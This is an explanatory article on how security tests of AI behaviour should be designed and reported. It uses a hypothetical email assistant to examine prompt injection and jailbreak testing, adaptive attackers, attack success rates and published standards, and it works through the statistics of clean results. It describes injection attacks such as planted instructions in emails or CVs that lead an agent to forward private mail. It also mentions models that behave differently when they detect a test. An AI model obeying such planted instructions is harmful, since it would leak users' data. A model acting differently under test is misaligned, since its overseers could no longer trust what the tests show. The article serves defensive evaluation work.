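# Evidence standards for testing the security of AI behaviour

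## What a security test of AI behaviour is meant to show

A behavioural security test examines what an AI system says or does while someone tries to make it break a stated rule. The rule might forbid a chatbot from explaining how to build a weapon, or an office assistant from sending a customer's files to a stranger. Testers write attacks, or have a program generate them, then run them against the system and count how many work. Developers publish the counts when they release a model. In June 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on the outside firm Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text the model reads. The meaning of such a result depends on what the testers did, which a reader can seldom work out from a single figure.

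### Why testers have to attack the system

Programmers can check ordinary software by reading its code as well as by testing it. For example, they can follow each branch of the code that checks a password to see whether any of them lets a wrong password through. A language model is a very large set of numbers, adjusted in training, that turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. The numbers contain no branches to follow and no line such as "do not forward private mail" that a programmer could check.

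A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The model can therefore refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that the verdict flipped between repeated runs at a rate of 19.4% at temperature 1.0 and 7.8% at temperature zero, the most stable setting. Testing each prompt only once misclassified 7.6% of prompts, and the study recommends at least three runs. Three runs may be enough to label most prompts correctly, but they can miss the rare answer that an attacker who can retry all day is looking for.

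A model also receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the security problem this creates in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). SQL is the language of database queries. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database executes it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the input separate from the command so that the database never executes the input. Language models have no equivalent separation. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's web page all become tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

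*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with older flaws, such as the buffer overflow and cross-site scripting, in which a computer treated an attacker's data as commands. Engineers found a structural fix for each of the older flaws, but the paper's table lists the fix for prompt injection as "open". Training, filters and special marks around untrusted text all lower the odds that a model obeys a planted instruction, and people find out by how much by attacking the model.

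### Attacks, attackers and the parts of a test

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden. An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions that a third party hides in material an AI agent reads, to make the agent act against its user. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, carries out the actions the model selects and feeds the results back to it. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a jailbreaker works against the intent of the model's designer, while an injector works against the intent of the user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking" and lists emails, websites and code repositories among its channels.

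A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse or attack, such as refusal training, a filter or a limit on tools. (The UK's AI Security Institute, in UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, uses the word for measures against misuse by users; it fits measures that protect users just as well.)

A threat model states what needs protection, who might attack it, through which channel and with what means. Narisetty and colleagues write one for agents that can send mail or move money. They want to protect the agents' consequential actions and the confidentiality of the data the agents can access. They trust only the developer's standing instructions and what the user types, so they treat incoming email as untrusted. They assume the attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel and knows the whole design, including its defences, but cannot alter the model or the software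 that enforces the rules.

That attacker is also adaptive, meaning it knows or learns how the defence works and changes the attack to beat it. Many tests instead use a fixed attack set, a list of attacks written before the test and not changed in response to the defence. The choice greatly affects the results. The research institute AI4I (2026) tried static templates, such as ciphers and role-play framings, about 50,000 times against each of two frontier models, and confirmed success in at most 0.2% of attempts. Nearly all the jailbreaks it confirmed came from attacks in which a second model rewrote the prompt after each refusal, and those usually worked within one or two rewrites.

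Every test also has a harness and a judge. The harness is the software that runs the test, connects the model to its tools and records what happened. The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The tester uses the judge's verdicts to compute an attack success rate, which is the share of either attempts or scenarios in which the attack worked. A developer has to specify which of the two a rate measures. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which were 4.7% when the attacker had one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

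### A mail assistant and 520 attempts

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads and summarises a user's incoming email and can write and send email. Anyone can give it text by emailing the user, and NIST describes an attack in which such a message gets the model to forward the user's email to the attacker. The company tests for this attack and reports "no successful injection in 520 attempts".

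The maker of the mail assistant has not said which version of the model ran in the test of 520 emails, or with which tools. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a measured rate always depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how the testers drew their sample, so it can change while the model stays the same. The setting can change the rate greatly. VentureBeat, reporting on Anthropic's February 2026 documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, gives an attack success rate of 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The rate also varies by channel. In *LivePI* (2026), injections by email succeeded in 2.0% to 20.0% of cases depending on the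 model, while group chat was more dangerous, apparently because the software gave other people's chat messages the same label as the user's when passing them to the model. If the mail assistant gains access to a team chat next month, the test of 520 emails will not show how well it resists attacks through that chat.

An attack success rate of zero can also come from a faulty test. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) separates an agent that reads an injection and does not follow it from an agent that finishes before reaching the injection. If the assistant summarises the latest twenty messages and the planted one is the fortieth most recent, all 520 attempts fail without testing whether the assistant would follow the injection. Narisetty and colleagues measured a 0% success rate on one set of office tasks, even with no defence switched on, and suspected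 a broken pipeline. The record of a representative run showed that the injection had reached the model, which ignored it and answered the user's question. They also checked that the agent could carry out three of the six attack goals when asked directly. The zero was real, but those tasks could not be used to measure whether a defence worked, because the attacks already failed without one. The usual precaution is to run the same test on a system known to be vulnerable, called a positive control. If the 520 messages fail against the control as well, the problem is in the test. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such reference systems but almost never report their scores.

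Tests also differ in the attacker they use. The maker may have copied 520 messages from a public list, or paid specialists to spend two weeks on the product. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers by whether they can see the model's internal numbers, only the probabilities it assigns to its outputs, or only the finished text. A stranger who writes to the mail assistant probably sees less than any of these, since he learns something only if mail comes back. A criminal who buys his own copy of the product sees as much as any customer.

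The word "attempts" is also ambiguous. The figure could mean 520 different messages tried once each, or 52 messages tried ten times each. If one expert sent them all and adapted each to the result of the last, Kaur would count a single trial, because the attempts are not independent. Even if all 520 attempts were independent and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.57%, on Kaur's figures.

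What counted as success is no clearer. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) divides an attack on an email agent into stages: the agent retrieves the message, the message gets past the defence, the agent calls a tool, the agent gives the tool the right arguments, and the attack reaches its goal. Suppose the assistant obeys a planted instruction to send out the user's bank statement but garbles the address, so the statement goes nowhere. A judge who looks at tool calls would record a success for the attacker, while one who looks for stolen data would record a failure. Some testers write down their rule. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), the judge is a model instructed to count an attack as successful only if the agent acted on the planted instruction towards the right target. That rule is sensible for theft, but it could miss a message meant only to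 make the assistant's summary misleading, which NIST also lists as an attack. Judges also make mistakes, and models that serve as judges can themselves be manipulated, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

Finally, the maker has not indicated how long the 520 attempts will count as evidence. NIST notes that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and may miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck would find. New attacks appear, and developers replace models, sometimes without changing the product's name.

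### The four entries of a test record

Some developers disclose much more than the mail assistant's maker did. For the injection test in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan collected 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents and planted text only where an arbitrary outsider could reasonably reach. It replayed each run on the Beam model from the point of injection, using text written by its attack program, Shade. An attack succeeded if the model accomplished the assigned objective. The result comes with two cautions. A run replayed on a different model can go in unexpected directions, and Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models. The second caution is serious because a low score might reflect Shade's lack of practice against Beam rather than Beam's resistance to attack.

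The gaps in the mail assistant's claim suggest a record with four entries.

| Entry | What it settles | What the maker might write |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The conditions that must hold for the result to mean what the maker takes it to mean | Model version and date; filter on; tools for reading, searching and sending without confirmation; a test mailbox with no link to real users; proof that the assistant opened each planted message; an unprotected copy as positive control |
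| Attacker capability | The attacker's access, knowledge, skill, computing power, number of attempts and time | Two specialists who know the design and the filter, can send mail to the inbox and see only what comes back; 40 hours and 520 messages between them, with freedom to revise after each |
| Acceptable result | The outcome, fixed before the test, at which the claim counts as supported | No mail leaves for an address the user did not choose, even a garbled one; a person checks every case the automatic judge marks as doubtful |
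| Review triggers | The events, fixed in advance, that oblige someone outside the team to examine the evidence again | A new model version; a new tool or channel; a successful injection against a customer; a published attack that beats a similar product |

The attack budget is the countable part of attacker capability, here the 40 hours and 520 messages. The completed record also shows that Kaur would count at most two trials, one for each specialist. The maker can no longer cite an impressive number, but someone else can check its claim.

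Much of this agrees with UK AISI, which advises developers to state what their safeguards must achieve, against which threat actors and under what assumptions, then to document the evidence and reassess it regularly. Developers have to set the acceptable result before the test, because a developer who sees three successful attacks first will be tempted to explain them away. Review triggers are useful alongside a regular schedule, because a yearly review does little good if the company gives the assistant access to the user's bank account in the second month.

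### Three claims of different strength

A maker can use the same 520 attempts to support three different claims. The most modest is that a known attack no longer works. For example, a researcher may have got the assistant to forward invoices, and the maker has since changed the filter. A fixed attack set is the right way to test that repair, with the attack run several times because outputs vary. The result is little evidence that the assistant would resist the same attack reworded, and David C warns that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Narisetty and colleagues write that fixed benchmarks measured "resistance to a known attack set" and that readers took this for resistance to attackers. The mistake came to light when Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences with adaptive attacks.

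A stronger claim is that a stated attacker fails within a stated budget. Supporting it requires an attacker who adapts and repeated attempts, both lessons that CAISI drew from its own experiments on agent hijacking. It also requires acknowledging that a better attacker might succeed. After a defence survived their adaptive attack, Narisetty and colleagues noted that "held" meant "held against this test".

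Opinions differ on how large the testers' budget should be. Nasr and colleagues want no artificial limit on computing power, because they argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day was never secure in the strong sense. NIST sees value in more limited tests, because closing off many routes can make an attack require more resources than would-be attackers are able or willing to use. For a mail assistant, NIST's view seems more practical, so long as the testers use at least the resources a thief would use to get into the mailbox. Automated attacks that succeed after one or two rewrites suggest that a thief may not need much.

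No number of failed attacks can support the strongest claim, that no attack works, because the message that succeeds may be one that nobody has sent yet. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at best fail to show that a defence is broken. NIST cites a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will bring it out, so training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model vulnerable. Cryptographers make claims about all attackers with a given amount of computing power, but they reason from formal definitions, and NIST judges that formal methods need more research before they can handle models of today's size. David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims to "stop" prompt injection.

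The maker of the mail assistant can still guarantee that no message will cause the assistant to send mail, but only by selling a less useful product that has no tool for sending it. An engineer can confirm this by checking the assistant's list of permissions, without attempting any attacks.

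## What published standards ask a test to record

If the maker of the mail assistant looked to published standards for help with its test record, it would find plenty of guidance on testing AI, nearly all of it voluntary or still in draft, but much less on attacks. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, leaves red-teaming (probing a system as an attacker would) out of its best-practice guide to evaluations. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI, finds that developers have no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. The texts that cover attacks mostly tell developers to document the system and to test it again when it changes. They give less guidance on how strong the attacker should be and how many successful attacks are too many.

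### The UK's five steps

The voluntary process that UK AISI recommends for misuse safeguards comes closest to the four entries of the record. In the first step, a developer turns a rule for users into a requirement on the system. In UK AISI's example, a policy that forbids users to carry out cyber attacks with the model becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent them from doing so. If someone then carries out an attack, the developer has failed to meet its own requirement, whereas under the policy only the user was at fault. UK AISI also recommends naming the threat actors and any assumptions. The mail assistant's maker could write that a stranger who can only email the user must not be able to make the assistant send mail.

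The developer then lists the safeguards it plans to use. System safeguards stop people with access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards keep threat actors from reaching it, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. For the mail assistant, these might be a filter on incoming messages, a check on who can open an account, and a team that updates the filter when new attacks appear. An account check doesn't stop a stranger's email, so the developer can see how much depends on the filter by writing the list next to the requirement.

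The third step is to document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. UK AISI accepts red-teaming of single components or of all the safeguards together, tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. It wants third parties to gather the evidence or assess the developer's. Testing one component at a time helps an engineer find the weak one, but the developer's claim is about the whole assistant, so at least one test should run with all the safeguards on.

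Next the developer plans regular reassessments, since people keep finding new jailbreaks. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will continue to meet them. UK AISI sees value in having outsiders critique this justification and in publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a lightweight template of concrete questions for the developer to answer. The template is useful mainly because readers notice a blank answer more easily than a fact missing from an announcement. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) applies the five steps to an imaginary assistant and treats the result as acceptable if expected harm stays below a set limit.

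The main weakness of the process is that the developer both writes the requirement and decides whether the evidence meets it. One company could hire attackers for an afternoon and another for a month, and both could complete all five steps. To limit that freedom, the GovAI report recommends that developers state their results on shared benchmarks, including how often safeguards block harmless requests. Without that figure, a filter that blocked every message would look perfect. The report also recommends a separate judgement for each major deployment, because a company may offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers.

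### OWASP's checklist

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is a voluntary checklist from a nonprofit foundation for software security. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, each assigned to one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most production systems. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other targets that have to withstand sophisticated attacks. The mail assistant reads private correspondence, so its maker would probably choose Level 2.

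Each requirement is an instruction to an auditor. Requirement C9.4.3, for example, reads "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An auditor can ask for the schedule and compare it with the logs. The *Preface* to OWASP's March 2026 draft of the standard says that an auditor can objectively verify whether each requirement is met, and rules out "subjective or aspirational guidance". A companion wiki lists audit steps and evidence to collect for each requirement. OWASP also asks people to cite the version along with the requirement number, because numbers may change between versions. A buyer can learn little from a seller's claim to meet the standard unless the seller names the version and level.

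The most relevant tests in OWASP's standard are in chapter 11, on adversarial robustness. *Adversarial Robustness & Attack Resistance*, the March 2026 draft of that chapter, preceded version 1.0, so a developer should check its numbers and levels against the final text. At Level 1, the draft calls for a test suite of red-team prompts and jailbreak probes that is "version-controlled and run on every model update or release". It also calls for testing models with high-risk functions against "known adversarial attack techniques relevant to their modality", meaning the kind of input they take. Level 2 adds an automated evaluator that measures the rate of harmful content and "flags regressions beyond a defined threshold".

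The draft requires adaptive attacks only at Level 3, where an auditor verifies that robustness evaluations use attacks "specifically designed to defeat the deployed defenses". The maker of the mail assistant could therefore meet Level 2 without testing it against adaptive attacks. This is a serious gap, since nearly all the jailbreaks that AI4I confirmed came from such attacks. Level 3 also includes a check on whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test, which matters because a model that does so could pass any number of test attacks and still fail in use.

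The draft is weakest on what result is acceptable. The purpose of the adaptive attacks is "to confirm no measurable robustness loss across releases", so an assistant that gave way to 30% of attacks in one release and 30% in the next would meet the requirement. Only one requirement in the chapter sets a firmer limit. It says that an attacker trying to work out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference) must do no better than random guessing. Random guessing is a natural pass mark for that attack, but for prompt injection the natural pass mark is zero successful attacks, which no test can establish.

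Much of Chapter 7, OWASP's January 2026 draft *Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance*, concerns ordinary engineering. It opens with Level 1 checks that the application rejects any model output that does not fit a strict format, and that other components treat the output as untrusted input. An auditor can confirm both without attacking the system. These controls would stop the mail assistant from passing a malformed command to its sending tool, but not a correctly formatted command containing a thief's address.

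OWASP volunteers have also written a manual for testers, the *AI Testing Guide*. It is an incubator project, OWASP's label for work at an early stage, although a version 1.0 exists. The guide consists of numbered tests, on subjects such as membership inference and goal alignment, and a template for writing more. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* sets out an order of work in which testers define the scope, study the system and identify threats and threat actors before they plan any attacks. A maker who followed that order would have a threat model but would still have to choose its own attack budget and pass mark.

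### The British code and the European standards

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is also voluntary, but it distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It requires developers to test every model, application and system before release, and requires the companies that deploy a system to test it again with the developer's support. It recommends that both use independent testers whose skills suit the system. The code doesn't set a minimum effort for these tests or define what result would count as a failure.

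The UK government's code is more specific about changes. Developers and operators have to reconsider security risks whenever they introduce or update a setting or configuration option. The mail assistant's maker, for example, would have to reconsider the risks before connecting the assistant to a team chat. If it built the assistant on another company's released model, it would also have to run its own evaluations of that model. The code also recommends keeping a log of changes to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. An outsider could use this log to check whether the assistant on sale is the one tested with the 520 attempts.

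The UK government meant the code to become the basis of a standard from ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications. The resulting document, EN 304 223, is a European Standard, which is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. According to HackerOne's *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, the standard keeps the code's two rounds of testing and its encouragement to use independent testers, and calls for testing under misuse and manipulation as well as normal use. HackerOne sells such testing, so it has reason to stress those passages, but its account closely matches the British text.

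ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024) is a technical report that describes test methods without requiring their use. A test case passes if it detects no vulnerability and fails if it detects one. The report distinguishes attacks by someone with full knowledge of the model from attacks by someone with none. Most of its methods come from research on image classifiers, in which an attacker changes an image slightly so that the model mislabels it.

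Two of ETSI's topics apply to language models better than the attacks do. One is the "test oracle problem", the difficulty of judging a result when nobody knows every correct output in advance. ETSI's remedies include metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For the mail assistant, a tester could plant an instruction in an ordinary newsletter and, without knowing what a perfect summary looks like, check that the assistant still writes to the same addresses as it did without the instruction.

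ETSI also describes measures of coverage, such as the share of a model's internal units that the tests have activated, which a tester can use to decide when to stop. High coverage may be weak evidence of robustness, though. ETSI's own bibliography includes a 2019 paper titled *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. ETSI excludes integration testing, which checks how the model works with the rest of a product. For an assistant that can send mail, this leaves out the stage where an injection does its damage.

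CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sets out cybersecurity specifications for AI systems. CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, sent it to their members for comment in May 2026.

### Drafts from NIST and ISO/IEC

NIST's documents on evaluation are voluntary, and most of the relevant ones are drafts. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reached its second public draft in January 2025. The first draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was open for comment until 31 March 2026. It covers benchmarks that software can run and score, so it doesn't cover human attackers who change tactics. In February 2026 CAISI published a finished report, AI 800-3, but it is about the statistical modelling of benchmark results.

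A further draft followed in August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), a four-stage method that organisations use to design their own assessments from a set of events and tools. NIST wants the method to work for anything from simple statistical models to agents. Because it is so broad, it is unlikely to specify details such as how many hours an attacker should have in a test of a mail assistant.

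The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, which will give guidance on planning and carrying out red-teaming, including objectives and attack vectors. Work began in April 2025, and in August 2026 the German standards institute still listed the project as an approved work item, so nobody can yet claim to comply with it. A working group has prepared a draft of Part 8, on assessing systems that take and produce text, with red-teaming as one of the methods. Developers can already use ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence. Testing of AI. Overview of testing AI systems* (2025), which applies an older series of software-testing standards to AI. Under it, testers choose their techniques according to the system's risks.

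Four of the texts are detailed enough to compare with the test record.

| Text and status | Preconditions | Attacker capability | Acceptable result | Review trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, five steps; voluntary | List of the safeguards in the planned system | Threat actors and assumptions, in the developer's words | Developer states a requirement, then argues that the evidence meets it | Regular reassessment |
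| OWASP, AISVS chapter 11; voluntary, wording from the March 2026 draft | Test suite under version control | Known attacks at Level 1, adaptive attacks at Level 3; no budget | Harmful content within the developer's own threshold; at Level 3, no loss since the last release | Every model update or release |
| UK government, code of practice; voluntary | Records of design, guardrails and limits; log of prompt changes | Threat model, preferably independent testers; no budget | None | New or changed setting |
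| ETSI, TR 104 066; technical report, no obligations | Model component, without the rest of the product | Full knowledge or none | No vulnerability detected by the time testing stops | None |

Most of the triggers in the last column require the developer to reassess, whereas a review trigger in the test record leads to a review by someone outside the developer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, part of a voluntary industry framework, goes further by calling for independent audits after significant changes or when new risks emerge.

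The attacker column has the most serious gap, because none of the four texts includes a way to measure an attacker. GovAI's report sketches "safeguard levels" defined by the threat actors a deployment can withstand. Laboratories that certify conventional security products have used such levels for decades.

### How Common Criteria scores an attacker

Common Criteria is an international scheme, drawn up by European and North American governments in the 1990s, for certifying products such as smart cards and firewalls. Certification is generally voluntary, though some public buyers require it. A laboratory examines one version of a product in one configuration and looks for attacks that work. It then follows a manual, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation*, to score each attack by what the attacker needed, with more points for harder attacks.

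Suppose the two specialists hired by the mail assistant's maker take five days to find a message that gets the assistant to forward a bank statement. The table gives the main steps on each scale in version 3.1 of the manual and scores their attack. The last column scores the attack of a stranger who later copies the same message from a public website.

| Factor | Points | Specialists | Stranger |
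|---|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 19 for more than six months | 1 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields | 6 | 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical information | 3 | 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 for unlimited, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult | 0 | 0 |
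| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke types | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **10** | **0** |

The specialists get three points for knowledge because the maker told them about the filter under a confidentiality agreement. They get none for access, since anyone can email the user, and none for equipment, since they used ordinary laptops. The manual calls attacks of up to 9 points "basic", those from 10 to 13 "enhanced-basic", those from 14 to 19 "moderate" and those from 20 to 24 "high". If the specialists' attack is the easiest one that works, the assistant can resist a basic attacker but not a stronger one. But if the evaluator judged the pair to be only proficient, the total would fall to 7 and the assistant would earn no rating.

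Much of the Common Criteria approach would be useful for language models. A certificate applies only to a particular version and configuration, so the claim includes the conditions under which it holds. The grade also depends on the easiest successful attack, whereas an attack success rate averages over easy and hard ones. If 519 of 520 attempts failed, a maker could truthfully report that figure, but a Common Criteria evaluator would focus on the attempt that succeeded.

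The scale's point values carry over less well to language models. An attack that takes a day or less scores zero for time. Yet a program can send a hundred messages in an afternoon, and attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded far more often with a hundred attempts than with one. A version for these models would need a factor for the number of attempts.

It would also have to decide how to treat an attacker who uses a model. A layman who uses a second model to rewrite his prompts has little expertise of his own. If he downloaded the program, an evaluator could call it standard equipment and score the attack at zero. If he had to develop extensive scripts, the equipment might count as specialised, for four points. Both scores fall in the basic band, even though the same attack done by hand might have taken an expert a week.

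The stranger's score of zero shows another difficulty. Publishing an attack lowers the score of conventional software too, but the developer can often fix the flaw and have the new version examined. The maker of the mail assistant can block the published message but can't be sure of blocking paraphrases of it. A language model's score would therefore need a date and a rule for rescoring the model when better attack programs appear.

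### Audits that complied and still fell short

Someone has to interpret a standard, whether it uses points or prose. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines how much room a standard can leave for interpretation, using the case of probabilistic genotyping software in forensic science. The software compares DNA from a crime scene with a suspect's profile and produces a likelihood ratio, which expresses how much better the evidence fits the hypothesis that the suspect contributed DNA than the hypothesis that someone else did. Before using the software on real cases, a laboratory has to test it on its own samples to find out where it is reliable. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results from evidence because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

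ASB 018, which the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published in 2020, sets requirements for these tests. Jin and colleagues found five public reports from US laboratories, totalling more than 280 pages. They turned each "shall" requirement in the standard into a question about the report and took the most lenient reading where the wording was ambiguous. All five reports could pass, but the researchers found that they fell short of the aims set out in the standard and its factsheet at every stage from the choice of samples to the final write-up.

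In the most instructive failure, two of the laboratories gave the software the true number of people whose DNA was in each sample, which they knew because they had mixed the samples themselves. An analyst has to estimate this number in casework. In a New York audit that used analysts' estimates, the analysts guessed too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and several false negatives followed. Entering the true number therefore removed a likely source of error from the test. A developer would do much the same by testing a model without the software that fetches its messages and sends its mail.

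The New York laboratory dismissed some of its false negatives by saying that a trained analyst would notice the odd intermediate results and run the software again, but it had not tested whether analysts do notice. The maker of a mail assistant may be just as tempted to say that users would spot a strange message in their sent folder. None of the five reports stated a limit beyond which the laboratory should not use the software, although setting one was a main purpose of the standard. Jin and colleagues blame undefined terms, requirements that treat connected matters separately, and wording such as "address" and "consider", which lets a laboratory comply with little or no testing.

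Only one of the five reports in the study, from Maryland, claimed to comply with ASB 018, and three predated it. All five concerned the same product, STRmix, and the researchers would expect about a hundred such reports to exist. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of software, which gives them experience with the subject and perhaps a view on it. The study shows that laboratories can take advantage of the standard's vague wording, but not how often they do. A developer looking for the easiest way to comply can read the standard as leniently as the researchers did. Jin and colleagues describe a similar problem with New York City's law on audits of hiring software, which leaves companies considerable discretion over whether it covers their product.

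The AI texts can be read just as leniently. The British code requires developers to test a system "as part of a security assessment process", and the mail assistant's original claim of 520 failed attempts would satisfy that without further detail about the model version or the attacker. OWASP's draft is harder to evade because an auditor can check for a version-controlled test suite. But a company could set its threshold at half of all attacks, and the auditor would still find "a defined threshold".

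Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what, the minimum they must do and the steps in between. They also want people other than the intended users to help write the standards, since users tend to ask for flexibility. For the mail assistant, such a standard might require the maker to run the test on an unprotected copy first, give an outside attacker who knows the filter at least 40 hours, and report every message that got through.

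## Statistics: how much a clean result proves

OWASP's draft lets a company set its own threshold for harmful output but gives no method for choosing it. Kaur offers a method that calculates the threshold from the number of trials, the failure rates that separate an unsafe system from an acceptable one, and how serious it would be to mistake either for the other. The mathematics is simple, and Kaur doesn't claim it is new, but finding defensible numbers to put into it is harder.

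### The highest failure rate that fits a clean result

Suppose each of the 520 messages sent to the mail assistant has the same small chance of working, independently of the others. If that chance were 1%, only about one test in 190 would end without a successful message, so a clean result makes a rate of 1% hard to believe. If it were 0.1%, 59% of tests would end that way. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would give the observed result less than a 5% chance. If none of the 520 messages worked, rates up to 0.57%, or one in 174, cannot be ruled out, and this figure is called the upper bound at 95% confidence.

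A shortcut called the rule of three estimates the bound by dividing three by the number of trials, which here gives 0.58%. Kaur takes it from a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The maker of the mail assistant could publish the bound at no extra cost, and buyers would learn more from it than from the claim "no successful injection". At a rate of 0.57%, a thief who sent one such message to each of 10,000 users would get into about 57 mailboxes.

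### Unsafe or merely imperfect

The maker also has to decide whether the assistant is good enough to sell. For this, Kaur compares an unsafe system, which has a failure rate of p1, with an acceptable one, which has a lower rate of p0. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance that the unsafe system produces it, divided by the chance that the acceptable system does. For n independent trials, it is:

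[(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. The closer the ratio is to zero, the more strongly the result favours the acceptable system.

Let p1 be 0.001 and p0 be 0.0005, since safety reports most often claim a reduction by half. An unsafe system then gets through 520 trials without a failure 59% of the time, and an acceptable one 77% of the time. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.77. If the maker thought the two equally likely before the test, a clean result should lower its estimate of the chance that its assistant is unsafe only from 50% to about 44%.

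With p1 at 0.01 and p0 at 0.005, the same clean result gives a likelihood ratio of 0.073, and the chance that the assistant is unsafe falls from 50% to about 7%. A clean result is strong evidence against failures that are common enough to expect in 520 trials.

Requiring zero failures may be too strict at these higher rates. An acceptable system that fails 0.5% of the time would pass all 520 trials only 7% of the time, so a maker who insisted on a clean result would reject most acceptable systems. By Kaur's formula, even one failure in 520 trials would favour the acceptable system by about seven to one. Accepting a system after one failure is reasonable for an assistant that occasionally writes something rude, but much less so for one that can send mail, because a thief can reuse the message that caused the failure. Kaur treats separately the question of whether a system can fail at all,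 since a single reproduced failure proves that it can and no clean result can rule it out.

### How costs set the sample size

The maker can err by releasing an unsafe assistant or by holding back an acceptable one. Let L be how many times worse the first mistake is than the second. Releasing the assistant makes sense when L times the odds that it is unsafe is at most 1. The odds after the test equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the likelihood ratio must be at most 1 / (L × prior odds).

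If releasing a system that leaks mail is a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and the odds before the test are even, the threshold is 0.01. The clean result on 520 messages does not meet it, even at the higher pair of rates. That result would justify a release only if the leak were no more than about 14 times as bad as the delay. Kaur converts such thresholds into sample sizes, again setting the acceptable rate at half the unsafe rate.

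| What a clean result should achieve | Unsafe system fails 1% of the time | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 trials | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Let an unsafe system pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Cut the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Cut the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The costs are a matter of judgement, and the maker has an incentive to estimate them low because it pays for a delay, while its customers suffer most of the harm from a leak. But if the maker publishes L, a customer whose bank statements could leak can object to the figure.

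Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that one result can shift belief within a given budget. In a test with fixed prompts, no result is stronger evidence of safety than a clean one, and rescoring or regrouping the answers afterwards can't raise the ceiling. If 100,000 trials is the practical limit, a clean result can't halve the odds that the system is unsafe once the unsafe rate falls below about 0.0014%. For such rare failures, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger tests and look for other kinds of evidence.

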